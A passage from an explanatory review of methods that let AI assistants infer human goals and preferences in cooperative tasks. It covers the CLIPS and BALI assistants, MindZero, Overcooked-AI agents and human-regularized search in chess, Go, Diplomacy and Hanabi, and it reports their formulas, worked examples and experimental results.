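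This is the short-sighted rule that Fern and colleagues used. It makes the assistant cautious when two goals call for different help. In another problem, the person asks the assistant to open a red door, and there are two. One leads to both the blue and the green gem. The other is a quicker way to the blue gem, which is the more likely goal, but puts the green gem out of reach. CLIPS opens the door that leads to both. A version that picked one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and planned only for that goal opened the riskier door 66% of the time.

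CLIPS can also do more than the person asks. When someone requests one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, CLIPS collects both.

### How well the assistant helped

The evaluation used 30 problems from Doors, Keys & Gems and 25 from VirtualHome, a simulated household where the person might be setting a table, preparing food or putting out drinks. Some baselines used the same planning model but only the person's words or only their actions. Two others followed the instruction literally, with the "efficient" one choosing whichever matching key or door was quickest and the "naive" one choosing any match. The last baseline was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, which was given the rules and a picture of the grid.

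The results for Doors, Keys & Gems include a comparison with 100 human participants. Each participant watched 15 problems, marked the gems the person in the problem might want and chose how the assistant should help.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Length of plan relative to CLIPS | Correlation with people's goal judgements | Correlation with people's choice of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
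| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 1.55 | – | 0.47 |
| Literal, naive | – | 1.54 | – | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Participants gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. They could not have averaged 1, because some problems leave several gems equally plausible. The correlation of 0.93 is higher than the correlation between a typical participant's answers and the group average, which was 0.85.

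In VirtualHome, CLIPS assigned the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. The other methods' plans were 30% to 48% longer than those of CLIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not collect human judgements in VirtualHome.

The figures for plan length come from a simulated person in both domains. This person followed a joint plan to the goal, and planned alone only when the assistant was ten times more likely to be acting at random than to be helping. The simulated person therefore closely matched the cooperative planner that CLIPS assumes. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves, based on conversations they had observed in exploratory studies. The human ratings are good evidence that CLIPS interprets these scenes as people do, but they don't show whether real people plan for both partners when they speak and move. Testing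 that would require recordings of people playing the game.

The gap between CLIPS and the other methods also depends on how the test was set up. The literal assistants stopped helping once they had done what the person asked, which accounts for some of their longer plans. In the main test, the assistants also stopped learning after the instruction. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let them keep learning from the person's actions, the method that used only actions produced plans 15% longer than those of CLIPS in the main test, instead of 68%. In VirtualHome the difference fell to 3%. CLIPS did slightly worse there when it kept learning, with plans averaging 12% longer, because in one problem the assistant and the simulated person got stuck waiting for each other. An instruction seems to be most valuable early, before the person's actions have revealed the goal.

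GPT-4V's poor score is out of date as a measure of language models. It did badly mainly because it misread the grid visually, overlooking doors and sometimes naming keys that did not exist. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) used the same kind of grid for 20 problems with clear, incomplete or ambiguous instructions. Its assistant, Tomcat, is a language model with a carefully written prompt and no separate planner. With GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, Tomcat did about as well as 52 people who played the assistant. The person giving the instructions was again simulated. The comparison slightly favours the machine, because the version that matched people had seven worked examples of the reasoning, while the participants had the same information as a version with two.

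### Goals that are not on a list

CLIPS goes through every possible goal, which is practical for four gems or a dozen household tasks. But when someone opens a full fridge and says "I want a quick Italian dinner", there could be far more possible dishes than a programmer could list. One way around this is to have a language model do some of the planner's work. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) still uses a set of candidate goals, but has a language model predict what the person would do under each one and compare the predictions with what they did.

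Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, drop the fixed list as well. In their system, BALI, a language model proposes possible dishes and scores how well each fits the person's words and actions. It adds and removes dishes as the cooking goes on. The robot then considers sequences of future actions in which the two partners take turns. It gives each action a score:

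S(a) = Σ w_g·F_g(a) + Σ w_l·F_l(a),

where F_g(a) is how strongly a possible dish g calls for the action, F_l(a) is the same for a stated preference l such as "healthy", and the weights w set the importance of each. Another language model supplies the scores for individual dishes and preferences. The robot adds up S along each sequence and takes the first step of the best one. An action that suits several likely dishes scores well, much as it would under the averaging rule in CLIPS. But the scores measure relevance and not expected future reward, so BALI has no Q or β in the usual sense.

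BALI can also ask questions, which CLIPS cannot. It asks when

H > C(t) × log n,

where H is the entropy of its belief, n is the number of plausible dishes and C(t) is the cost of interrupting. This cost is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. Dividing both sides by log n makes the rule easier to follow, because H / log n is 0 when the robot is certain and 1 when all the dishes are equally likely. Suppose the robot gives one dish a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each, so that H / log n is about 0.68. If the cost starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5 over eight steps, the robot will wait until the fifth step after its last question before asking again.

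The robot then picks the question that should reduce the entropy most. If two of four equally likely breakfasts are hot and two are cold, asking "warm or chilled?" halves the list. Asking about fruit would be useless if all four contained it. Ghose and colleagues describe the robot as asking only when the expected information is worth the interruption, but their rule for when to ask depends only on how uncertain the robot is. The robot could therefore interrupt someone even when the best question would reveal little.

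The main test used 967 simulated sessions with 30 recipes that the robot did not know in advance. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Without questions, the robot took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps, compared with 11 to 13 for the rival methods. Its best guess about the dish was right 57.5% of the time, hardly better than the strongest rival's 56.7%. But the right dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, and it probably took fewer unnecessary steps because it chose steps that suit several dishes.

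With about two questions per session, the robot's best guess was right 75% of the time and unnecessary steps fell to 4.1. With a larger language model, accuracy rose to 79% and unnecessary steps fell to 3.1. Ghose and colleagues also report that, with questions, the robot's last wrong guess came within the first 7% of a session on average. That is hard to reconcile with 79% accuracy, since a robot that stopped guessing wrongly so early should be right more than 90% of the time.

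BALI took more unnecessary steps when it didn't know the recipes. When the researchers gave it the list of 30 dishes and a large collection of ways to make each one, it averaged only 0.12 unnecessary steps per session without questions and none with questions.

Three members of the research group who had not worked on the project tried the system with a real robot arm. One asked for "something healthy" and began fetching vegetables. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and inferred from the answer that they were making a salad. The participant marked one of the robot's later steps, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, which is a long wait for someone in the middle of cooking. Three trials are too few to show whether people would find the robot's questions helpful or irritating.

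### Learning to infer goals without labels

Most of that delay comes from consulting language models and searching through possible actions while the person waits. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does the heavy computation during training instead. It trains a small language model to immediately list several possible goals from a person's actions, with a probability for each.

The obvious way to train it would be to show it many examples labelled with the person's true goal, but such labels are expensive and often unreliable. MindZero uses a reward that requires none:

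R = Σ q_i·log[P(actions | g_i) × P(g_i)] − Σ q_i·log q_i,

where q_i is the probability the model gives to its i-th suggested goal g_i. The first sum rewards goals that are plausible in advance and make the observed actions likely. The second is the entropy of the model's answer, and it discourages the model from putting everything on one goal.

In the kitchen example from the start, with equal priors and a planner who reaches for the correct side 90% of the time, the products inside the logarithm after a reach to the left are 0.45 for tea and 0.05 for coffee. The reward is −0.80 if the model assigns all the probability to tea and −1.20 if it splits the probability evenly. The reward is highest, at −0.69, when the model assigns 90% to tea and 10% to coffee, which matches Bayes' rule. The model can therefore learn to imitate inverse planning without labels for what the person wanted.

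The trained system will also learn any mistakes in the model that supplies P(actions | g). If that model assumes a careful planner but the real person acts from habit, training will make the system reach the wrong answer faster. Zhang and colleagues calculated this probability with a planner in a simple grid world and obtained it from a large language model in a simulated household. Neither version treats the person as planning for both partners, and they name reasoning between partners as future work.

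In the grid world, a simulated person wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, and a helper tries to help them finish faster. With MindZero, the helper raised the person's speed by 23% to 25%, depending on model size. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no benefit because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round. However, MindZero's prompt included the fact that the person always picks up the nearer object first, and the other models' prompts did not. The simulated person planned almost perfectly (β = 100) but took a random action 15% of the time, so their behaviour was an additive mixture of planning and a uniform default.

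In the household, where the partner was also simulated, the best version of MindZero produced a speedup of 19.1%. The same small model without the training reached 2.3%, GPT-5.2 9.4% and Gemini-3-Flash 17.7%. The speedup fell to 10.3% when the researchers trained the model to name only one goal instead of several, and to 5.2% when they removed the entropy term, which made the model confident too soon. Judging in advance whether a goal was plausible made less difference, but it kept the model from doing well by naming a goal that includes every object in the house, which can explain almost anything the person picks up.

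Zhang and colleagues then replaced the simulated person with 12 real people, who each controlled the main character in four household tasks. They were 19.7% faster with MindZero than alone, with a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, but only 2.6% faster with the untrained model. Because the participants used the helper themselves, this is more direct evidence of useful assistance than the human ratings of CLIPS and Bayesian Delegation. The gain was also close to the one with simulated partners, though 12 people are too few to show that the simulation is accurate in general. Gemini-3-Flash, with no special training, made the same people 23.4% faster, but the difference from MindZero was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). MindZero's main advantage in this test is therefore that it provided similar help with a much smaller and cheaper model.

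## Fixed personal preferences in a cooperative cooking game

A cook may have preferences beyond finishing the dish. She may enjoy fetching plates, or prefer tomato soup even when onion soup would be quicker, and these preferences can last from one meal to the next. Many experiments on such partners use Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Wang and colleagues, whose cooks inferred each other's subtasks, used a different game.

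Two chefs share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a chef can move in one of four directions, wait, or use whatever is in front of them. The game has five original kitchens. In Cramped Room the chefs easily bump into each other, and in Coordination Ring they must move around a loop without blocking each other. Forced Coordination separates them, so neither can serve a soup alone. Asymmetric Advantages gives each chef a shorter route to different things, and in Counter Circuit the best strategy is to pass onions across a counter.

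### Agents that had only played with themselves

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built this environment to test *self-play*, in which an AI system learns by playing with copies of itself. Self-play had already produced programs that beat experts at competitive games such as Go. A human mistake in such a game only helps the program. For example, a move that would earn 3 points against a perfect opponent earns 7 when the opponent slips. In a cooperative game, a program that assumes its partner will make the best move may choose a move that would earn 8 points, then get 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

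The researchers recorded pairs of people playing the game and kept between 12 and 17 games of about three minutes for each kitchen. They split these games in half and trained a simulated player on each half using *behaviour cloning*, in which a model learns to predict the action a person took in each situation. An assistant could practise with the first simulated player, and the second stood in for an unfamiliar person in the tests.

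Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the stand-in for a human player, they struggled to match even a simple imitation of human play. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, they used only one of the two pots and waited for its soup while their partner filled the other. An agent trained with a cloned player learned to use both pots.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the cloned player scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and than an agent trained with a small population of other agents (p < 0.01). It outscored both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. These results exclude games in which people did not try to cooperate, often because they were testing what the agent would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play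 was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The gap was also smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real players learned to work with the self-play agent, which the cloned player could not do.

The cloned player may have helped because it behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, rather than because it resembles people. An agent that practises with it therefore meets a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the main cause, because training with a population should also make an agent robust but had not solved the problem. However, their population had only three members.

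By 2023, the best published result with the cloned stand-in on one side of Asymmetric Advantages was 141 points in 400 steps, or about seven soups. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) then reimplemented three methods that use larger, more varied populations and no human recordings, and these scored between 283 and 292. Part of the increase probably came from careful tuning, but the result suggests that variety can replace much of the human data, at least when the partner is a cloned stand-in.

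### A partner who likes tomatoes

Those varied populations are still limited, because every simulated partner in them learns to earn the same points. Yu and colleagues show the problem in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Onion soup and tomato soup are worth 20 points each, but the tomatoes are farther away, and a soup that mixes the two is worth nothing. Simulated partners that maximize points therefore all cook onions. An assistant trained with them drops onions into a pot where its partner has already put tomatoes, which ruins the soup.

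Their method, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play*, gives each simulated partner private rewards:

R_partner = w₀·R_task + Σ w_k·φ_k, with the sum running over all listed events k.

R_task is the ordinary reward for soups, and φ_k indicates whether event k has just happened. The weights w are the part of the model that stays fixed for a given partner. Roughly half of the partners have w₀ = 1 and share the team's aim, while the rest have w₀ = 0 and care only about their private rewards.

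A program draws each of the other weights at random from a short list. In the kitchens with only onions, taking a clean dish is worth 0 or 10. Taking an onion, putting one in a pot and collecting a finished soup are each worth −10, 0 or 10, and delivering a soup is worth −10 or 0. Distant Tomato has more events, including ruining a soup, which can be worth 10.

One possible partner in Distant Tomato gets 20 points for taking a tomato, 10 for putting one in a pot, the usual 20 for a served soup, and nothing for other events. If she takes all three tomatoes and puts them in the pot, and the team serves the soup, she earns 3 × (20 + 10) + 20 = 110. An onion soup earns her 20, so cooking tomatoes makes sense for her even though it takes longer and the team scores 20 either way.

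Each simulated partner learns by trial and error alongside a temporary teammate. The partner maximizes its own reward and the teammate maximizes the team's points, until neither can do much better by changing alone. Yu and colleagues train 36 partners this way. Many turn out alike, because different weights can lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers keep the 18 that differ most. They measure the variety of a set of partners by comparing how often each event happens in their games:

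D = Σ Σ c_k·|n_k(i) − n_k(j)|, summed over all pairs of partners i and j and all events k.

Here n_k(i) is the average number of times event k happens in a game with partner i, and c_k is 1 divided by the highest such average for any partner. If one partner puts 12 onions and no tomatoes into pots, another puts in 9 tomatoes and no onions, and no partner exceeds these numbers, these two events add 1 each to D. The selection starts with a random partner and repeatedly adds whichever one increases D most. Without filtering, the final assistant's score with the cloned stand-in in Counter Circuit fell from about 107 to between 80 and 89, depending on its starting position.

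The researchers add 18 partners that care only about the ordinary score, taken from early, middle and late stages of training so that their skill varies. The assistant then plays with partners chosen at random from these 36, without being told which one it has. Its neural network has a memory of the game so far, and can learn that someone who has just fetched two tomatoes will probably fetch a third. This serves the same purpose as Bayes' rule, but the network doesn't produce an explicit probability for each preference.

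The assistant maximizes the team's points, whereas in an assistance game it would share its partner's private reward. It helps with tomato soup because a finished tomato soup scores points and a mixed soup doesn't. If a partner simply enjoyed piling dishes on the counter, the assistant would have no reason to help.

Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed human policy, some private reward makes that policy the partner's best choice. The proof uses a Boltzmann planner and sets the rewards so that differences in Q match differences in the person's log action probabilities. The result doesn't cover people who adapt, such as those who gave way to the robot when carrying a table. It also allows a different reward in every state, so it doesn't guarantee that a short list of events will be enough.

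### What happened with real players

The method's largest gain came with a simple scripted player that keeps putting tomatoes into pots in Distant Tomato. The new assistant averaged 278 points with this partner, compared with 23 for the best of the three rival methods.

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with all four assistants and ranked them, then played 24 games trying to score as much as possible. The researchers slowed the assistants down because players in earlier studies had felt uncomfortable when the AI was much faster than they were. The table shows average scores across both starting positions. Fictitious Co-Play includes half-trained partners to represent less skilled players, and the other two rival methods reward variety among the partners.

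| Kitchen | Hidden-Utility Self-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy | Trajectory Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 327 | 330 | 327 | 324 |
| Coordination Ring | 187 | 183 | 188 | 181 |
| Counter Circuit | 157 | 123 | 136 | 109 |
| Distant Tomato | 319 | 336 | 328 | 322 |
| Many Orders | 383 | 317 | 321 | 324 |

In Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, the new assistant had the lowest average score, although scores varied so much between games that the differences may be due to chance. People who are trying to score have a good reason to cook onions whatever they prefer. The new assistant handled tomatoes better than the others. On average, it made 1.41 tomato additions per game to pots that already held tomatoes, which the others never did, and it ruined fewer soups.

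The assistant's clear gains were in Counter Circuit, where it passed more onions across the counter, and in Many Orders, where it collected 5.6 soups per game from a middle pot that the other assistants mostly ignored. Neither gain obviously depends on guessing a partner's personal preferences. The assistant may have learned to use more of the kitchen by practising with partners who behave oddly.

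The free-play rankings are better evidence on preferences because nobody had asked the volunteers to score points. In every kitchen except Coordination Ring, more volunteers ranked the new assistant above each rival than below it. In Coordination Ring, the Maximum Entropy assistant ranked ahead of it. With 12 people in each kitchen, the rankings for any single kitchen are only a rough guide.

### Preferences about the partner

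People also have preferences about how their partner works. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) measured these preferences by letting people set their AI partner's adjustable weights. Its method, Behavior Shaping, gives the AI private rewards for delivering soups, putting onions in pots and plating soup. During training, the weights on these rewards change at random from game to game and the AI can see them, so a single network learns many ways of playing. A person can later switch between them.

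In a first experiment, 59 people compared a self-play agent with this AI, whose weights were set to zero. In four of the five kitchens, teams with the new AI scored significantly higher and most people preferred it. The exception was Forced Coordination, where the same chef performs all three rewarded actions, so changing the weights did little to vary the AI's training partners.

In the second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the AI. They could set one version to encourage, discourage or ignore deliveries and onions. Another had fixed settings that they could see, and the third had hidden settings. They rated each version on a 21-step scale. At the same score, they rated the version they could control 1.55 steps more effective and 1.39 steps more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings. One more soup raised these ratings by slightly less, 1.25 and 1.23 steps.

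Seeing the settings accounted for much of the difference in predictability. People found the controllable partner no more predictable than the one with fixed, visible settings, but they rated it more effective and enjoyable. When people had chosen the settings themselves, these ratings depended more on whether the partner followed them.

For their last game in each kitchen, most people chose the controllable partner. In three kitchens they tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value a predictable partner over a higher score. People may instead not have known which settings scored best, since each person had tried at most three of the nine combinations before choosing.

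### Who writes the list of preferences?

Both methods can represent only the preferences that a programmer thought to include. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing suitable events takes knowledge of the task. They argue that a few events are enough to describe what people typically prefer in Overcooked, and suggest that future systems could learn the rewards from data. McDonald and Gonzalez defend writing the list by hand because the behaviours that existing methods discover automatically may not match anything a person would expect, and people need to understand a setting to use it.

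That defence works for a control panel, but less well for a model of an unfamiliar person, who may have a preference nobody listed. Someone might always walk clockwise round Coordination Ring, for example, and none of the events listed for that kitchen covers direction. Tests with scripted players give some indication of how well the method handles preferences outside its list. One scripted player keeps putting onions on the counters, which has no reward of its own in the onion-only kitchens. With this player, Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 108 in Counter Circuit, well above the best rival's 89, but in Coordination Ring it scored 121, slightly below the best rival's 124.

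### Mistakes that repeat

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* needs no list of tastes, because it assumes that everyone wants the ordinary reward and that people differ only in their consistent mistakes. Every possible policy has a probability:

p(π) ∝ p₀(π) × exp(β·J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. The starting weight p₀ favours policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. The formula has the same form as the multiplicative combination of habit and planning.

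Suppose a player in Coordination Ring can carry onions clockwise or take a slightly longer counterclockwise route. In this invented example, 80% of players usually go clockwise, 20% usually go counterclockwise, and everyone keeps to their usual direction 90% of the time. A Boltzmann planner with the same average behaviour takes the longer route with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. The table shows what each model, given the reward, predicts after the player has taken the longer route several times in a row.

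| Trips the longer way so far | Independent errors | Distribution over policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 26% | 65% |
| 2 | 26% | 86% |
| 3 | 26% | 90% |

A whole kitchen allows too many policies to list, so the method uses a neural network that takes the current situation and 1,000 random numbers as input. Each set of random numbers produces a different way of playing. Training rewards the network both for playing well and for producing varied players. A second network learns from 50,000 simulated games to predict a player's next action from what they have done so far.

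*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* tested these predictions on the human games that Carroll and colleagues had recorded in three kitchens. Measured by cross-entropy, the method did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, while a Boltzmann planner and a self-play agent did no better than random guessing. The new method trained without human recordings and adapted to each player during a single game of less than three minutes, but it needed the correct reward and about 50 million simulated steps for each kitchen. The cloned model needed recordings from the same kitchen, but only half of the original set, or six to eight games per kitchen.

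The comparison with random guessing makes the Boltzmann planner look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay" (the player did nothing), so a model can score well just by predicting "stay". This is why a version of the new method that had no information about the reward seemed to rival behaviour cloning. When the "stay" actions were left out, that version did badly and the Boltzmann planner improved. Behaviour cloning and the new method still did better than the planner, but the new method predicted the right action slightly less often than behaviour cloning.

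Assistants trained with players drawn from the distribution also worked better with a cloned stand-in for a human player than those trained with a Boltzmann planner, though they did not always match an assistant trained with a cloned player. Giving them a memory of their partner's actions made little difference, which is surprising if the benefit comes from learning each partner's habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* suggests that assistants with memory may simply be hard to train. None of the assistants were tested with real people.

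The model also gives a low starting probability to policies that depart far from good play. Always cooking tomatoes in Distant Tomato loses many points, so the model needs more evidence before it predicts that a partner will do this. With Hidden-Utility Self-Play, designers can make partners who prefer tomatoes as common in training as they wish.

### Planning done during training

None of these simulated partners plans during the game. A trained network takes the state of the kitchen as input and outputs a probability for each action, without comparing their consequences. That comparison happened during training, over millions of practice steps. In the terms of the two-step task, the network acts more like a habit learner than a planner, even if its habits are good.

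This matters little while the kitchen stays the same. Carroll et al. and Yu et al. both trained separate agents for each kitchen. But if someone moved the tomatoes, an agent trained to prefer them might keep walking to the old place. The preferences could carry over to a new kitchen, but the policy would probably need more training.

Flawed training can also produce behaviour that looks like a preference. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents with a competent cloned player from the start, many of the agents learned to stand back and let the cloned player cook. An observer who saw only the finished agent could easily conclude that it disliked cooking. The researchers solved this problem in most kitchens by starting with self-play and introducing the cloned player gradually.

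Carroll and colleagues also tested an assistant that planned by searching ahead during the game, but this was practical in only two kitchens, and only if the cloned partner always took its most probable action. The planner did well when it had an exact model of its partner. When it planned for one cloned player but was paired with the other, the two often got stuck repeating the same moves until the game ended. Programs for chess, Go and Diplomacy have combined a cloned policy with search more successfully.

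## Imitated habits corrected by search: chess, Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi

Websites for chess, Go and other games keep records of millions of human games, so researchers cloning human play have far more data than the few hours of recordings from Overcooked. A clone trained on these records predicts people's moves well but often plays worse than they do, while a program that searches ahead plays well but chooses moves that people rarely would. Jacob and colleagues combined the two approaches in *piKL*, a family of methods that search for good moves while penalising departures from the clone's predictions.

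### Why copying and searching each fall short

The best-known models that imitate human chess players are the Maia networks, each trained on games by players within a narrow band of ratings. The one for players rated 1900 to 1999 predicts their moves 53% of the time. But as Jacob and colleagues point out, it plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in the fastest games, when people also have to rely on intuition.

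Strong players often choose a move by calculation, because giving up a knight may win in one position and lose in another that looks nearly the same. A clone can learn how often people give up a knight in such positions without learning to calculate when it is right. Weak players are easier to match. The clone of the weakest group seems to outplay them if it keeps mostly to its most probable moves, because beginners make different mistakes and few of those mistakes are the most common move in a position.

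Search can play well but often chooses moves that people wouldn't. Versions of the Go program KataGo, the best of them stronger than any human, matched professionals' moves only 35% to 43% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained to imitate professional games. Strange moves matter most when other people, such as a partner or the other drivers at a four-way stop, act on what they expect to happen.

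### From a penalty to the multiplicative formula

piKL looks for the policy π that maximises expected value minus a penalty:

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π ‖ π0).

Here π0 is the cloned policy, which serves as the default, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The *KL divergence* measures how far π has moved from π0:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a)·log[π(a) / π0(a)].

The formula averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each action has become, weighting each action by how often the new policy takes it. The result is zero if the two policies are identical. It grows when the new policy often takes actions that people rarely take, and is infinite if the new policy takes an action that the clone never would.

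The multiplicative combination follows in a few steps. If π is already the best policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another cannot improve the total. The benefit of adding a little probability to action a is Q(a) − λ·log[π(a)/π0(a)] − λ, so this has to be the same for every action. The final λ never varies, which means that Q(a) − λ·log[π(a)/π0(a)] equals some constant c. Rearranging gives

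π(a) = π0(a) × exp((Q(a) − c)/λ).

Since c only scales the probabilities so that they add up to one,

π(a) ∝ π0(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

This is the multiplicative combination with β = 1/λ. A heavy penalty therefore corresponds to a planner with little influence.

Suppose a chess player is choosing between three moves, A, B and C. Most people in her position play A, which looks natural but loses a pawn. B is sound, and C looks odd but is stronger than B. The values are chances of winning.

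| | Value | Clone | λ = 0.5 (β = 2) | λ = 0.1 (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Move B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Move C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Average chance of winning | | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| KL divergence from the clone | | 0 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

At λ = 0.1, the products of π0 and exp(Q/λ) are 14.1 for A, 37.1 for B and 20.2 for C, and dividing each by their total of 71.3 gives the last column. The most likely move is B, which is neither the clone's most likely move nor a perfect planner's choice. Always playing C would raise the chance of winning to 0.60, but subtracting the penalty of 0.1 × log(1/0.05), or 0.30, would leave a score of 0.30. Copying the clone exactly scores 0.37 with no penalty, and the policy in the table scores 0.43 after its penalty. When λ falls to 0.01, C receives more than 99.9% of the probability.

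### Chess and Go

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one at a time. At each position along the way, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c·π0(a | s)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where N(s, a) counts how often it has already tried move a in position s, and N(s) is the total for all moves there. When the program reaches a new position, a network estimates who will win, and the program updates Q for every move that led there. The second term is a bonus for moves that people often play, which shrinks each time the program tries them. The share of visits each move receives becomes its probability.

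Earlier work had shown that this procedure approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty. The penalty averages the logarithms over the clone's choices instead of the new policy's, so the resulting policy doesn't exactly match the exponential formula. But a large constant c still reproduces the clone, and a small c favours the best move. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty made little difference.

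Search with only 50 simulated continuations per move improved the prediction of human moves. The table gives the result for the best value of c in each case.

| Players | Exact moves predicted, clone | Exact moves predicted, with search | Cross-entropy, clone | Cross-entropy, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | – | – |
| Chess, rated 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 1.476 | 1.465 |
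| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 1.440 | 1.418 |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 1.388 | 1.359 |

These gains are small, but the same search won about 88% of its games against the plain clone in both chess (at the 1900 level) and Go, so a few corrected moves can evidently decide a game. With less weight on the clone, the program won 92% of its chess games and 95% of its Go games, and still predicted people slightly better than the clone did. Reducing the weight further raised its win rates again but made its predictions worse than the clone's.

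Search helped most with players who probably plan more. The gain grew with the players' rating, and at the 1900 level it rose from 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games to 2.2 points in 15-minute games with extra time for each move. This pattern is better evidence than the average gain that search captures something about human planning. However, the programs played only against each other, so their win rates don't show how well they would play against people.

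### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player needs other players' help to win, but can betray them at any time. In the version without talking, players can signal their intentions only through their moves. Everyone moves at once, so ordinary tree search doesn't work.

Jacob and colleagues instead took up to 30 likely actions for each player from a clone and simulated the turn hundreds of times. In each simulation, every player chose an action based on its average value against the other players' earlier choices, with a penalty for departing from the clone. The program then played its average policy. If the clone favours no action over another, this procedure leads to *quantal response equilibrium*, a model from economics in which all players are Boltzmann planners responding to each other.

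The test placed one copy of this program among six clones, where an equal share of the points would be 14.3%. At λ = 0.1 it scored 21.1% and predicted human orders about as well as the clone. At λ = 0.001 it scored 52.7%, while the same search with no penalty scored 46.5% and predicted human orders much less accurately. The penalty probably raised the score because it also applied to the simulated opponents, which made them more like the clones the program was facing. Unlike in chess and Go, search never clearly predicted people better than the clone alone.

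### Hanabi and the cost of mismatched partners

In Hanabi, two or more players work together to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. They can see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on a limited supply of hints. Each card played correctly earns a point, up to 25, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero. Players develop conventions, such as treating a hint about a card as a suggestion to play it, and a partner who doesn't share them can easily misread a hint.

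Jacob and colleagues trained a clone on about 236,000 two-player games, averaging 15.9 points each, from an online site, and then combined it with search. The table shows how often each version predicted the human move, and how well two copies of it played together when they sampled their moves from the policy.

| Version | Human moves predicted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 63.6% | 8.8 |
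| λ = 10 | About the same | 15.2 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| Search with no penalty | 25.3% | 20.2 |

The clone scored well below the people it copied. It sometimes sampled very unlikely moves, and in Hanabi a few blunders can lose all the points. When two clones always played their most probable move, their average score rose to 19.7, above the human average. A clone's skill therefore depends heavily on how the program picks from its probabilities.

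Search with no penalty also did worse than search with a mild one. Each player searched as if its partner were following the clone, but the partner was searching too. The penalty kept both players close enough to the clone that this assumption stayed nearly true. An assistant and a person might benefit in the same way, since each has to act on expectations about the other.

### A population of partners with different λ

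People who play Hanabi differ greatly in skill. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) model these differences by varying λ. A player with a high λ stays close to average human play, while one with a low λ follows the same conventions but corrects more mistakes.

They generated 250,000 games between simulated players. Before each game, each player drew a λ from one of four bell-shaped distributions centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. They then trained a new network to imitate these games, giving it the centre of the player's distribution as an input so that it could play at several levels. Two copies playing together averaged 21.8 points at λ = 10 and 22.7 at λ = 1.

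Hu and colleagues then trained an agent to play well with this network, which drew a new λ for every game. Such an agent may discover odd moves that get good replies from the simulated partner but would confuse a person. To discourage this, they had the agent choose the action with the highest Q(a) + 0.1·log π0(a). A move that people play ten times as often as another gets an advantage of 0.23 points, about a quarter of the value of one card. During real games, the agent also searched ahead to catch disastrous moves in situations it had not met in training.

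The researchers recruited 56 testers with a wide range of experience. Each was due to play one game with a human expert, one with the new agent and one with a baseline agent. The baseline was trained against the plain clone, the method Carroll and colleagues had used in Overcooked. The testers played under random usernames and could not agree on conventions beforehand.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline agent | With the new agent |
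|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
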